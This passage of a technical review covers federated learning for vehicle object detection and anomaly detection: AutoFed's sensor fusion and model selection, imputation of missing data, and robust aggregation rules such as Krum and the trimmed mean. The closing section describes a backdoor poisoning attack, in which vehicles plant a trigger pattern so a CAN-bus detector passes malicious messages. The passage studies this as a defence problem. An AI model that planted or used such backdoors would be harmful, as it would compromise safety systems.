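The finished AutoFed model reached a median AP of 0.71 with both sensors, 0.57 without radar and only 0.12 without lidar, so radar barely substitutes for lidar. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Oxford's narrow roads are part of the reason. Most other vehicles were close by, where the lidar could detect nearly all of them, and the model may have learned to neglect the radar. The autoencoder's task is also much harder when lidar is missing. It has to generate 36 channels, most of them about height, from radar, which does not measure height, whereas replacing a radar image means condensing 36 channels into one.

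Results from the same Oxford recordings show that the radar itself is not so poor. *Robust Multimodal Vehicle Detection in Foggy Weather* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MVDNet, a centrally trained lidar and radar detector. *Modality-Agnostic Learning for Radar-Lidar Fusion in Vehicle Detection* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested MVDNet with one sensor's image left blank and developed an improved version, ST-MVDNet.

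| Detector | Both sensors | Without radar | Without lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFed | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| MVDNet | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| MVDNet, also trained with blank sensor images | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| ST-MVDNet | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The overall scores are not directly comparable because only AutoFed had to handle missing labels, although the other three detectors also trained on partly degraded data, with simulated fog in about half of the lidar images. The relative losses are more informative. Without lidar, AutoFed lost 83% of its AP and the original MVDNet only 19%, even though MVDNet had no autoencoder and had never trained with a blank sensor. One likely reason is that MVDNet processes the lidar and radar data separately when proposing possible vehicles, so it can propose one from radar alone, whereas AutoFed merges the two sensors' features first.

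Simply adding blank images to the training data helped MVDNet little and made it worse when both sensors worked. Li, Park and colleagues got better results with two copies of the network. The "teacher" copy always receives both sensors. The "student" also receives examples with one sensor blanked out and is trained to match the teacher's predictions for them, so it learns to find with one sensor what it would have found with two. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's.

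So AutoFed's 0.12 reflects how it combines and replaces sensors more than a limit of radar, at least for the detailed rotating radar on the Oxford car. Many radars are far coarser. Qian and colleagues note that in nuScenes, another driving dataset, an average frame has about 35,000 lidar points but only 200 radar points. AutoFed still reached an AP of 0.687 on nuScenes, close to its Oxford score. This fits the suspicion that it relied mainly on lidar on both datasets.

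### Keeping the models that lie closest together

AutoFed also filters the trained models, because the loss and the autoencoder cannot fix every problem. Zheng and colleagues showed why filtering is needed by simulating 40 vehicles. Each vehicle had between 10% and 100% of its labels, some lacked a sensor, and each was equally likely to have clear, foggy, rainy or snowy data. After ten training passes, about half of the models formed a cluster and several others lay far from it. Averaging all the models gave a precision about 10% lower than training on uniform data.

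The selection works as follows for N vehicles.

1. Every vehicle trains the shared model on its own data and sends the server its new parameters.
2. The server sets the number of models to keep, M = c · N. In the best setting, c is 0.4.
3. For each model, the server finds the M − 1 other models closest to it and adds up their distances.
4. It picks the model with the smallest sum, together with its M − 1 neighbours.
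5. It averages these M models and sends the result to all N vehicles, including those it left out.

If Sᵢ is the set of the M − 1 models closest to model i, the score in step 3 is

dᵢ = Σ(m in Sᵢ) distance(wᵢ, wₘ)

The averaging rule Krum also scores models by their distances to their nearest neighbours.

Suppose ten vehicles train a model with one parameter. Five drive in clear weather, three drive in snow, and two have a defect. AutoFed keeps four of the ten models, so each vehicle's score is the sum of the distances from its model to the three nearest others. Comparing updates would give the same distances as comparing models, because all the vehicles started from the same model.

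| Vehicle | Update | Sum of distances | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | yes |
| Clear 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes |
| Clear 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Clear 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | yes |
| Clear 5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | no |
| Snow 1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | no |
| Snow 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | no |
| Snow 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | no |
| Faulty 1 | 9.0 | 14.7 | no |
| Faulty 2 | 12.0 | 20.7 | no |

The second and third vehicles tie for the lowest score, but choosing either one selects the same four vehicles, whose average is about 0.9. FedAvg would give 3.5, while the average of the eight healthy vehicles is 1.8. The selection removes both faults and is closer to the healthy average than FedAvg is, but it also excludes half of the healthy vehicles, including every one that drove in snow.

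The rule selects the tightest group of a given size, which may not be part of the majority. If four of the ten vehicles ran the same defective software and all sent exactly 9.0, the distances between them would be zero, so the server would keep those four and exclude the six healthy vehicles. Similarly, if four vehicles failed to train and returned the old model unchanged, the distances between them would also be zero, and the shared model would learn nothing. The faulty models would not have to be identical, only more alike than the healthy ones.

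### Searching among millions of parameters

AutoFed finds the nearest neighbours with a k-d tree. The tree splits the models into two halves at the median value of one parameter, then splits each half at the median of another, and so on. When searching the tree, the server can skip a branch if its boundary is farther away than the neighbours it has found. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding the neighbours for all N vehicles takes time proportional to N · log N, compared with N² for measuring the distance between every pair.

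This advantage disappears for models as large as AutoFed's, which takes up about 62 megabytes, or roughly 15.6 million parameters at four bytes each. A tree of 20 models can split them on at most 19 of these parameters. The distance to a boundary depends on a single parameter, whereas the distance between two models combines the differences in all 15.6 million. If two models typically differ by 0.001 in each parameter, the straight-line distance between them is 0.001 · √15,600,000, or almost 4, while the nearest boundary is only about 0.001 away. The server can therefore almost never skip a branch and ends up comparing nearly every pair.

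With 20 vehicles, there are only 190 pairs of models to compare. This takes about 3 billion subtractions, which a server can do in seconds. With 10,000 vehicles, there would be 50 million pairs and almost 800 trillion subtractions in every round. The server could reduce this number by first compressing each model into a few thousand numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between models. A harder problem is that the comparison treats a difference in any of the 15.6 million parameters as equally important, although a small change in some of them may affect the detections far more than a large change in others.

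### What the selection adds

Zheng and colleagues removed the three parts one at a time and trained each version for 150 rounds. The columns show AP at different minimum overlaps between predicted and true boxes.

| Version | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.65 | Overlap 0.8 | Mean, 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoFed | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.371 | 0.461 |
| Standard loss | 0.707 | 0.660 | 0.212 | 0.405 |
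| No autoencoder | 0.692 | 0.657 | 0.189 | 0.396 |
| No selection | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.272 | 0.342 |

At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, removing the selection hurts detection by far the most. At 0.8, which requires more precise boxes, removing the autoencoder or the new loss hurts detection more than removing the selection.

AutoFed's score without selection is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, in which AutoFed scored 0.71, FedAvg 0.68 and FedProx, a variant that keeps local models close to the shared one, 0.58. Without selection, AutoFed is essentially FedAvg with a better loss and better imputation, so it should score at least as high as FedAvg, but it scored only 0.542. Perhaps the vehicles' data were more damaged in the ablation, or training without selection was so unstable that the result depended on when it ended. One of the numbers could also be a misprint. In the demonstration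 with 40 vehicles, precision was about 0.6 with selection and 0.5 without. Selection therefore seems to add 0.19 in one experiment and 0.1 in another, while in the main comparison all three parts of AutoFed together add only 0.03 to FedAvg. Working code could help resolve the discrepancy, but it is scarce in this field. *FedPylot* (2024), which presents another system for federated object detection in vehicles, describes that system as one of the few with an open implementation.

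### The cost of leaving out 60%

AP peaked when the server kept 40% of the vehicles and discarded the other 60% in every round. In the fleet of 20, this setting discards 12 models, which were trained on 24,000 of the 40,000 samples. If 2 of the 20 vehicles were faulty and the server caught both, it would also exclude 10 of the 18 healthy ones. If none were faulty, it would still exclude 12, because the share is fixed and does not depend on how far apart the models are.

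The peak may not apply to other fleets, because the best share probably depends on how many vehicles have poor data. In the demonstration, half of the vehicles lacked at least half of their labels, and a share of 40% suits such a fleet better than one in which 2% of the cars have a fault. Zheng and colleagues tried only shares between 20% and 55%, so they did not test a milder filter that keeps, say, 80% of the models. They also did not try giving outlying models less weight, which worked better than exclusion in the tests of FedNS.

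The excluded vehicles also train their models and upload 62 megabytes each, so in a fleet of 20 the server discards about 750 megabytes per round. Zheng and colleagues calculate that AutoFed needs less than a tenth of the communication of centralized training, in which each vehicle would send 660 megabytes of sensor data per round. But their vehicles keep the same 2,000 samples throughout, so in centralized training they would have to send them only once. AutoFed converged in about 10 rounds, and after 11 rounds a vehicle has uploaded more megabytes of model parameters than it would have of sensor data.

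A vehicle that misses one round can return in the next. If the server chose vehicles at random, only 0.6% of them would miss all of the first 10 rounds. But the server leaves out outliers, and a car that drives on unusual roads or in unusual weather may be an outlier every time. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often each vehicle was selected, or whether those left out were the ones with missing labels, missing sensors or bad weather. They conclude that the model learned from all the vehicles, including the unusual ones, because its precision in the demonstration with 40 vehicles stopped changing after about 70 passes. However, precision would also stop changing if the server kept choosing the same 16 vehicles.

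### Fog, rain and snow

The weather tests offer indirect evidence on what happens to unusual vehicles. AP fell from 0.71 in clear weather to 0.65 in simulated fog and 0.63 in simulated rain and snow, and AutoFed did better than the other methods in all three. The researchers credit the selection step with letting the model learn from unusual conditions, but they did not report testing AutoFed without selection in each kind of weather, which would be needed to show this. If the training fleet had the same mix of weather as in the demonstration, about three quarters of the vehicles had recorded fog, rain or snow. Bad weather would then have been normal, so we can't tell from these tests what would happen to one car in snow among 19 in sunshine.

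The fog was fairly dense. If its density of 0.05 per metre is read as the share of light lost per metre over short distances, a laser pulse returning from a car 20 metres away keeps about 14% of the strength it would have in clear air. From 50 metres, it keeps less than 1%. This agrees with *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020), which puts the range of modern lidars in fog or snow at under 20 metres. Radar waves are much longer than the droplets are wide, so they pass through almost unaffected. A model that uses radar well should therefore cope well with fog, and AutoFed's small loss may be due as much to nearby traffic and working radar as to the choice of vehicles. Real snow also changes things the simulation does not, such as the shape of parked cars and the width of the road.

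### Weighting and personalizing instead of excluding

Later systems have moved away from choosing vehicles by distance alone. In FedMobile, the server tests each client's model on its own dataset. It weights each client in proportion to the client's amount of data, its score on this test, and how much its training reduced the loss on the test data. Without this weighting, accuracy on FLASH fell from 57.6% to 53.8%, but accuracy on C-MHAD, one of the human movement datasets, rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. The approach does not require a vehicle to resemble the others, but the weights depend on what the test data cover. If the server has no images of snow, a client whose model has learned to drive in snow gets no extra weight for it.

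Other systems personalize the model by keeping part of it local to each vehicle. According to *FedCKA*, the recent 3D detection systems FedM2Former and FedPillarNet use this approach to handle differences between vehicles. In *BLOSSOM* (2026), which includes tests on heart recordings, clients with only some of the measurements contributed more useful updates when part of the model stayed local. Similarly, a car without radar could share what it learns from its lidar without forcing the rest of the fleet to adapt to the missing radar. If a car's lidar is misaligned, the local part of its model might learn to correct for the misalignment, which would protect the shared model but could also hide the fault from the server.

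## When the filled-in data are wrong

AutoFed trains on generated radar and lidar data as if a sensor had measured them. If the generated data are wrong, a vehicle can carry out every training step correctly and still send a faulty update.

Suppose a car passes five objects at distances of 20, 40, 60, 90 and 100 metres, but its sensor records nothing beyond 80. The true mean is 62 metres. If the software fills the two gaps with the mean of the three distances it has, the mean of all five becomes 40. If it fills them with zeros, the mean becomes 24.

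Suppose the shared model has a single parameter, the typical distance to an object, which already has the correct value of 62. Each car trains until the parameter fits its own data. A car with complete data sends an update of 0, a car that fills gaps with the observed mean sends −22, and a car that fills them with zeros sends −38. If one faulty car is averaged with four healthy cars of equal weight, the shared value falls to 57.6 with mean filling or 54.4 with zero filling, and the server can look for the outlier. But if all five cars fill gaps with the mean, have the same sensor and meet similar traffic, they all send −22, so the shared value falls to 40 and there is no outlier to detect.

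### Why a value is missing

How well software can fill a gap depends on what caused it. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which go back to Donald Rubin.

Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the data. A loose plug might drop one distance reading in ten, whatever is in front of the car. The remaining readings are then a fair sample, and filling the gaps with their mean gives the right overall mean on average.

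Data are called "missing at random" if the losses depend only on values the car did record. For example, an overloaded computer might drop more distance readings the faster the car drives. Distances tend to be longer at motorway speeds, so the mean of the remaining readings is too low. But the car records its speed, so it can fill each gap using readings taken at the same speed.

Data are missing not at random if the losses depend on the unseen value itself, as with the sensor that loses everything beyond 80 metres. Dark cars are a real example. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a white car with a normal number of lidar points beside a black one with almost none. Dark surfaces reflect less of the laser pulse, and as *SurfFill* (2025) explains, the lidar misses a reflection that is too weak to tell from background noise. An object's size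 and shape also affect how many points it returns. In the roadside measurements of *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a bicycle 20 metres away returned about as many points as a car at 40 metres.

The same missing readings can belong to a different category if the car has another sensor. If a radar still measures the two distant objects at 90 and 100 metres, whether a lidar reading is missing depends on values the car has recorded, and the gaps are easy to fill. Even without a radar, knowing the cause helps, because software could use the 80-metre limit to fill both gaps with 80, which gives a mean of 56 instead of 40.

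A more advanced imputation model may not solve the problem, because it learns from observed values, which may differ systematically from the missing ones. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) corrects for this by weighting some observed examples more heavily than others, which reduced the error by an average of 3% in simulations. But this can't help if the car has no readings beyond 80 metres to reweight.

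### Good guesses that still bias training

Even when values are missing at random, filling them in generally biases training. Genans and Scornet (2026) proved in *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* that if values go missing independently of one another, the bias in the gradient is roughly proportional to the share of missing data. Filling them in more accurately reduces the bias, but eliminates it only if it recovers the missing values exactly.

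Their remedy is to hide more data on purpose, measure how much the gradient changes, and extrapolate back to no missing data. If g(p) is the gradient with a share p missing, the simplest version is

g(corrected) = 2 · g(p) − g(2p)

In the one-parameter model, the same formula can be applied to the mean. Suppose the car loses 40% of its distances completely at random and fills them with zeros. The mean is then 37.2 on average. Hiding more readings until 80% are missing lowers it to 12.4, and 2 · 37.2 − 12.4 gives the true value, 62. But if the sensor loses the two distances beyond 80 metres, the corresponding means are 24 and 8, and the formula gives 40, because it corrects the error from the zeros but not the error from losing only distant objects.

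Filled-in values can also be accurate on average and still distort the data. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values*, removed half the values of one variable in simulated data and replaced them either with the best prediction or with that prediction plus random noise of a realistic size. When the other variables were only weakly informative, the best prediction shrank the standard deviation from 1.04 to 0.82. It also reduced the share of extreme values, defined as the top 10% of the complete data, to 5.4%, or to 3.9% when missingness depended on an observed variable. With added noise, both figures stayed almost exactly right, although the squared error of the individual fills doubled. Losing extreme values is a problem for driving, where they may be the ones that matter most, such as a very short distance to the car ahead. It is also a reason to be careful with the results of federated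 imputation methods, which researchers usually rank by the error of individual fills.

### Learning to fill gaps together

A car whose sensor reaches only 80 metres could learn from cars whose sensors reach further. In federated imputation, clients jointly train a model that fills gaps in data, and each client then applies it to its own data. Three methods from 2023 to September 2026 differ in what the clients share and which gaps they can fill.

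*Fed-MIWAE* (Balelli, Sportisse and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of the three and was designed for hospitals. Each hospital first sends the mean and standard deviation of every variable so that all the hospitals can put their data on the same scale. They then train a shared autoencoder and exchange only its parameters. To fill a gap in a patient's record, the autoencoder generates many complete records that could fit the observed values and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit best.

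The test data came from 311 people, some healthy and some with Alzheimer's disease, with 130 variables from brain scans and cognitive tests. Balelli and colleagues removed 30% of the values, either completely at random or depending on observed values. In the hardest test, one client had only patients and the other only healthy people. When the removal depended on observed values, Fed-MIWAE had a normalized squared error of 0.43, compared with 0.46 for a random forest trained on the pooled data and 1.09 for filling with the mean. It also beat the autoencoders that clients trained alone, though the only evidence given is a graph. When each client scaled its data with its own mean and standard deviation, the error rose to 0.55. Cars could have the same problem. If a city car and a motorway car each subtract their own average speed, the shared model receives the same number for very different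 speeds.

*Federated Imputation under Heterogeneous Feature Spaces* (Hocine, Medjadji and colleagues, 2026) addresses clients that measure different variables, as cars from different model years do. In its method, FedHF-Impute, clients send the server a list of their variables and the correlations between them. The server links each variable to those most correlated with it and sends this map to all clients. The clients then use FedAvg to train a graph neural network that estimates missing values from the linked variables. The method does not fill in variables that a client never measures.

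Hocine and colleagues tested FedHF-Impute on air-quality readings, intensive-care records and factory sensor data. They split the data among four clients, each with a random 60% of the variables, and hid test values at random. They call their non-federated comparison methods centralized but trained them separately on each client's set of variables, so these are the closest thing to a local comparison. On air quality, FedHF-Impute's error was slightly higher than that of the best of these methods (0.71 against 0.68). It was slightly lower on intensive care (0.94 against 0.95) and much lower on the factory data (0.82 against 1.12). FedHF-Impute's three test errors match its best validation errors to four decimal places, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

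*Fed-ReMasker* (Papathanail, Poursoleymani and colleagues, 2026) can also fill in variables that a client has never measured. Clients share summary statistics for scaling and then the parameters of a transformer. During training, the transformer hides 30% of the observed values and learns to reconstruct them. The shared model learns how a variable relates to the others from the clients that measure it, and the remaining clients can use the model to fill that variable in.

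Papathanail and colleagues tested Fed-ReMasker on six synthetic and three real datasets, with 3 to 10 clients. They removed up to 30% of each client's variables and then 10–50% of the remaining values, all completely at random. In another test, they put similar records on the same client, so that which variables were missing depended on the data. They did not compare Fed-ReMasker with local imputation. Its error was 3% higher on average, and 7% higher with ten clients, than that of the same transformer trained on pooled data. It is unclear how it would perform with thousands of cars.

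They compared all three methods directly, along with Cafe, which gives each client its own mix of the other clients' models, depending partly on which data they lack. The table shows the error as a fraction of each variable's range. PhysioNet is the intensive-care dataset.

| Method | Single values, average | Whole variables, average | Single values, PhysioNet | Whole variables, PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
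| Mean of all clients | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.115 | 0.136 |
| Fed-MIWAE | 0.118 | 0.203 | 0.142 | 0.225 |
| Cafe | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.122 | 0.165 |
| FedHF-Impute | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.136 |
| Fed-ReMasker | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.105 | 0.128 |

Fed-ReMasker is clearly the best on average, but on PhysioNet, where the variables are only weakly correlated, it beats filling in the mean by less than 10%, and Fed-MIWAE and Cafe do worse than the mean. A carmaker should therefore check that its imputation model beats the mean, for instance by hiding some measured values and trying to recover them. This check would not reveal the 80-metre problem, because it can only use values that the sensor delivered.

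The tests of the three methods don't cover cases where a single value is missing because of what that value is. Balelli and colleagues leave this case to future work. The tests also don't measure how much the filled-in data harm a model trained on them, which is what a fleet operator would most want to know.

### Using uncertainty to weight an update

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values. If five fills for a missing distance are 88, 90, 91, 92 and 94 metres, the estimate is fairly precise. If they are 30, 55, 90, 120 and 160, the mean is also 91, but the estimate is mostly guesswork. Fed-MIWAE can produce multiple fills, and Balelli and colleagues drew 30 for one test subject to show the uncertainty.

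A vehicle could report this spread with its update, and the server could give an uncertain update less weight or leave it out. The vehicle could also train once on each filled-in version of its data and compare the resulting updates. This would take more computing time but be more informative, since a very uncertain value may hardly affect the update.

The medical system from *Probabilistic Feature Imputation and Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Federated Aggregation*, which fills in missing text reports for chest X-rays, weights clients by their uncertainty. It makes no repeated draws and instead predicts a variance for each generated feature. If uₖ is client k's average variance, its weight is

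Wₖ = 0.4 · nₖ / n + 0.6 · cₖ / Σⱼ cⱼ, where cₖ = exp(−uₖ / 0.2)

For two clients with equal amounts of data and average variances of 0.1 and 0.4, the weights are about 69% and 31%. Every client keeps at least 40% of its FedAvg weight, however uncertain it is, so the rule never excludes a client. The weighting helped about as much when 40% of clients lacked text as when 80% did. The actual errors rose steadily with the predicted variance.

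Nobody appears to have tested using imputation uncertainty to weight or withhold updates from vehicles. FedMobile, by Liu and colleagues, comes close, but its weights depend on the server's test data, not on how uncertain the filled-in features are. *Privacy-preserving and Uncertainty-aware Federated Trajectory Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Peng, Song and Wang, 2023) uses uncertainty to select vehicles, but only the uncertainty in predicting where other road users will go.

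The approach would miss some of the worst errors. If the imputation model has learned only from distances of 20, 40 and 60 metres, it may draw 30 values that all lie in this range, though the true distances are 90 and 100. The spread of the drawn values reflects only the uncertainty that the model can represent. The approach might also give less weight to a healthy car on an unusual road because the values filled in for a brief gap are very uncertain, just when the car's other data are most valuable.

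### From tables to lidar and cameras

The tests of Fed-MIWAE, FedHF-Impute and Fed-ReMasker all use tables, such as medical records or air-quality readings, where an empty cell marks a missing value. When a black car returns no points to a lidar, the scan contains no such marker, and the car's location looks like open road. The software therefore cannot detect the gap, and even a perfect imputation method would not help.

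Researchers could test this case with simulated losses. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark for 3D perception, removes some of the lidar points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles but keeps the boxes that mark their true positions. Researchers could use a federated version to measure how such losses change each car's update and whether imputation corrects the update.

Images and scans also have far more values than these tables, the largest of which has 590 variables, and a low average error is weaker evidence that the fill is good. A pedestrian may occupy a tiny part of an image, so a fill that leaves the pedestrian out can still have a low average error. If the pedestrian is equally likely to be in either of two places, the fill with the lowest expected squared error shows a half-strength pedestrian in both. AutoFed's autoencoder generates whole lidar images, but AutoFed's detector reached an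 AP of only 0.12 without real lidar data.

The timing of the gaps differs too. *Multimodal Federated Learning under Dual-Axis Modality Missingness* (2026), which includes tests on wearable health sensors, simulates failures in bursts because real sensor failures often cluster in time. Software can fill in a single lost camera frame using the frames just before and after it, but during a ten-second gap on a motorway the car travels about 300 metres, so the earlier frames show little of the road it is now on.

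*Multi-Modal Beamforming with Model Compression and Modality Generation for V2X Networks* (Shang, Hoang and Yu, 2025) uses real traffic data from cameras, lidar, radar and GPS, and reconstructs missing inputs with a generative model. But the sensors are at the roadside, the training is not federated, and the task is to aim a radio beam at a vehicle, which can succeed even if the reconstructed scene lacks a pedestrian.

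## Comparing updates with one another: averaging rules and anomaly scores

If a vehicle's own checks miss a fault, the server can still compare its update with those of the other vehicles. Plain averaging doesn't do this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single bad participant can move any weighted average to any value. For example, if four vehicles send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, a fifth can bring the average to zero by sending −4.0. A broken sensor doesn't aim for a particular value, but plain averaging puts no limit on the damage it can do by chance. The server can limit that damage by using an averaging rule that resists outliers, or by scoring each update for how unusual it is and dropping the most unusual ones.

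### Five rules that resist outliers

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter j, the server sorts the values from all n vehicles and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two:

w(new)ⱼ = median(w₁ⱼ, w₂ⱼ, …, wₙⱼ)

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The server removes a share β of the values at each end, which is k = β · n values, and averages the rest:

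w(new)ⱼ = (sum of the values ranked k + 1 to n − k) / (n − 2k)

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both rules can tolerate bad vehicles if these make up less than half of the total, but for the trimmed mean, the fraction cut from each end (β) must be at least as large as the share of bad vehicles. The operator therefore needs an upper estimate of that share to use the trimmed mean, but not to use the median.

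Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. If the server expects at most f bad vehicles, it gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours (the set Nᵢ):

s(i) = Σ(j in Nᵢ) ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The server then applies only the update with the lowest score. If each score were the sum of squared distances to all the other updates, two attackers could control the result. One would send an extreme value, and the other would send the average of all the updates, which always has the smallest sum. With four healthy updates around 1.0 and one attacker at 100, a second attacker's update of 20.8 would be selected. Krum ignores the distant update when scoring the others, so this attack fails. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of vehicles and f is the number of faulty ones, so it allows three bad vehicles out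 of ten. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) tolerates any number below half.

Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so it uses more of the fleet's data than Krum does. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, although Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof only for a slower version that recomputes the scores after each choice. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues proved that the usual version is robust if fewer than half of the vehicles are bad and m is at most n − f. AutoFed's selection step closely resembles Multi-Krum.

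The geometric median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the vehicles' models:

w(new) = the z that minimizes Σₖ αₖ · ‖z − wₖ‖

Here αₖ is the weight of vehicle k, usually its share of the data. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, adapted this rule to federated learning and included sensor malfunctions among the causes of corrupted updates. The rule tolerates corrupted updates as long as they carry less than half of the total weight. When weights follow data, a single faulty car that had recorded more than the rest of the fleet combined would exceed this limit. In their experiments the rule matched FedAvg when few updates were corrupted, but it required three times as much communication.

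No rule can tolerate half. If five vehicles send 1.0 and five send 9.0, the numbers don't reveal which group is healthy.

### The same answer for a fault and for snow

The table shows the result of each rule for the five updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, and again with the faulty 9.0 replaced by a valid 3.0 from a car that has driven in snow. The server is configured for one faulty vehicle, so the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and Multi-Krum keeps four updates. In the second column, all vehicles have equal weight.

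| Rule | Bad vehicles tolerated out of 10 | Result with the faulty 9.0 | Result with the valid 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Median | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 4, if β = 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Krum | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then picks an update with the lowest score. In the first case, the scores are 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 126.41, so it picks one of the two vehicles that sent 1.0. In the second case, the car from the snow scores 7.61, still hundreds of times more than the others. For single numbers, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

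In the second case, all five vehicles are healthy and their average is 1.4. Each robust rule still gives the same result as it did for the fault, because these rules limit the influence of rare values whether or not those values are wrong. The results would also be the same if the car had sent 30 or 3,000.

The median and trimmed mean discard individual values for each parameter separately, so the car from the snow still influences parameters where its values are ordinary. Krum discards every update but one, so in a fleet of 100 healthy cars it discards 99 updates in each round.

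Rules that work on each parameter separately can discard what healthy vehicles have learned. Suppose three healthy vehicles have each learned something different and send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every parameter is zero, so the shared model doesn't change. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average.

### What the guarantees promise

Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's robustness by its worst possible error:

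κ\* = largest possible value of ‖result − healthy average‖² / (mean squared distance of the healthy updates from their average)

They show that κ\* is at least f / (n − 2f) for every rule. The square root of κ\* gives the error as a multiple of the typical distance between a healthy update and the healthy average. With one bad vehicle in ten, no rule can guarantee an error below 0.35 times that distance, and with four in ten the limit is 1.4 times. For one bad vehicle in ten, their upper bounds on the error are about 2.6 times the distance for Krum and 1.6 times for Multi-Krum when it keeps nine updates.

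A guarantee of this kind depends on how closely the updates from healthy vehicles agree, and updates from cars on different roads may agree poorly. The original proof for Krum is stricter and assumes that all healthy participants draw their data from the same distribution. With one bad vehicle in ten, it also requires the typical error of a healthy vehicle's gradient to be less than about a fifth of the true gradient's length.

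The rules can work very well when healthy vehicles hold similar data. Yin and colleagues divided the MNIST digits at random among 40 machines and mislabelled every image on two of them, labelling 0 as 9, 1 as 8 and so on. The two machines trained normally and sent updates of moderate size. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median restored it to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.

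### Six rules on the CAN bus

The CAN bus, the internal network over which a car's control units exchange messages, has no strong authentication, so an intruder can inject false messages. Software can learn to recognize these messages. Uddin, Nayeem and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, trained such a detector with FedAvg and the five robust rules. In their experiment, the bad vehicles are those that corrupt the training, not those with false messages on their network.

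The dataset has 4.6 million CAN messages, just under half of them attacks. Each message is described by 12 numbers, such as its identifier and contents. Ten simulated vehicles had 20,000 messages each, and the share of attacks ranged from 10% to 90% across vehicles. The neural network is tiny, with fewer than 1,000 parameters, and training took 30 rounds.

One to four vehicles swapped the labels "normal" and "attack". In other tests, four vehicles multiplied their updates by 2, 5 or 10. The table shows F1 scores on 100,000 test messages. The last two columns show results with four bad vehicles.

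| Rule | No bad vehicles | Swapped labels | Updates multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.906 | 0.693 | 0.656 |
| Median | 0.911 | 0.836 | 0.911 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.906 | 0.732 | 0.655 |
| Krum | 0.907 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.910 | 0.887 | 0.890 |
| Geometric median | 0.908 | 0.880 | 0.913 |

A detector that flagged every message would score about 0.655. FedAvg and the trimmed mean did no better when the bad vehicles multiplied their updates by 5.

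The trimmed mean failed because β, the fraction of values dropped at each end, was too small. With four bad vehicles out of ten, β has to be at least 0.4, but Uddin and colleagues tested only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3, the score rose to 0.754 with swapped labels and 0.831 with multiplied updates. At 0.4, the rule would drop four values at each end and average the middle two, which gives the median.

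Four bad vehicles out of ten is also more than Krum's original guarantee allows, yet Krum seems to have rejected all four. Its accuracy, precision, recall and other scores were the same to four decimal places under both kinds of corruption, so it probably chose the same healthy vehicles each time. Even perfect exclusion does not replace the good data the bad vehicles would otherwise have supplied. Krum's F1 score fell from 0.907 to 0.852, perhaps because the six healthy vehicles it could choose from had a different mix of messages than all ten.

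Plain averaging (FedAvg) often did about as well as the robust rules when the corruption was milder. Without bad vehicles, all six rules scored within 0.006 of one another. With one vehicle swapping labels, FedAvg scored 0.900, while the median, Multi-Krum and the geometric median each scored 0.908. With two such vehicles, FedAvg fell to 0.834, while the others scored 0.890 to 0.905. When four vehicles doubled their updates, FedAvg scored 0.909, slightly above the median at 0.907, and only the geometric median did better, at 0.912.

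The third type of corruption was a backdoor. Four vehicles added a specific pattern to a fifth of their training messages and labelled those messages as normal, to teach the detector to let through any message with the pattern. The detector let through 99% of such messages with FedAvg, 96% with the median and 95% with the geometric median, but only 4% with Multi-Krum. FedAvg scored higher than Multi-Krum on ordinary messages (0.906 to 0.897), so anyone choosing between the two with a normal test would have picked the compromised model.

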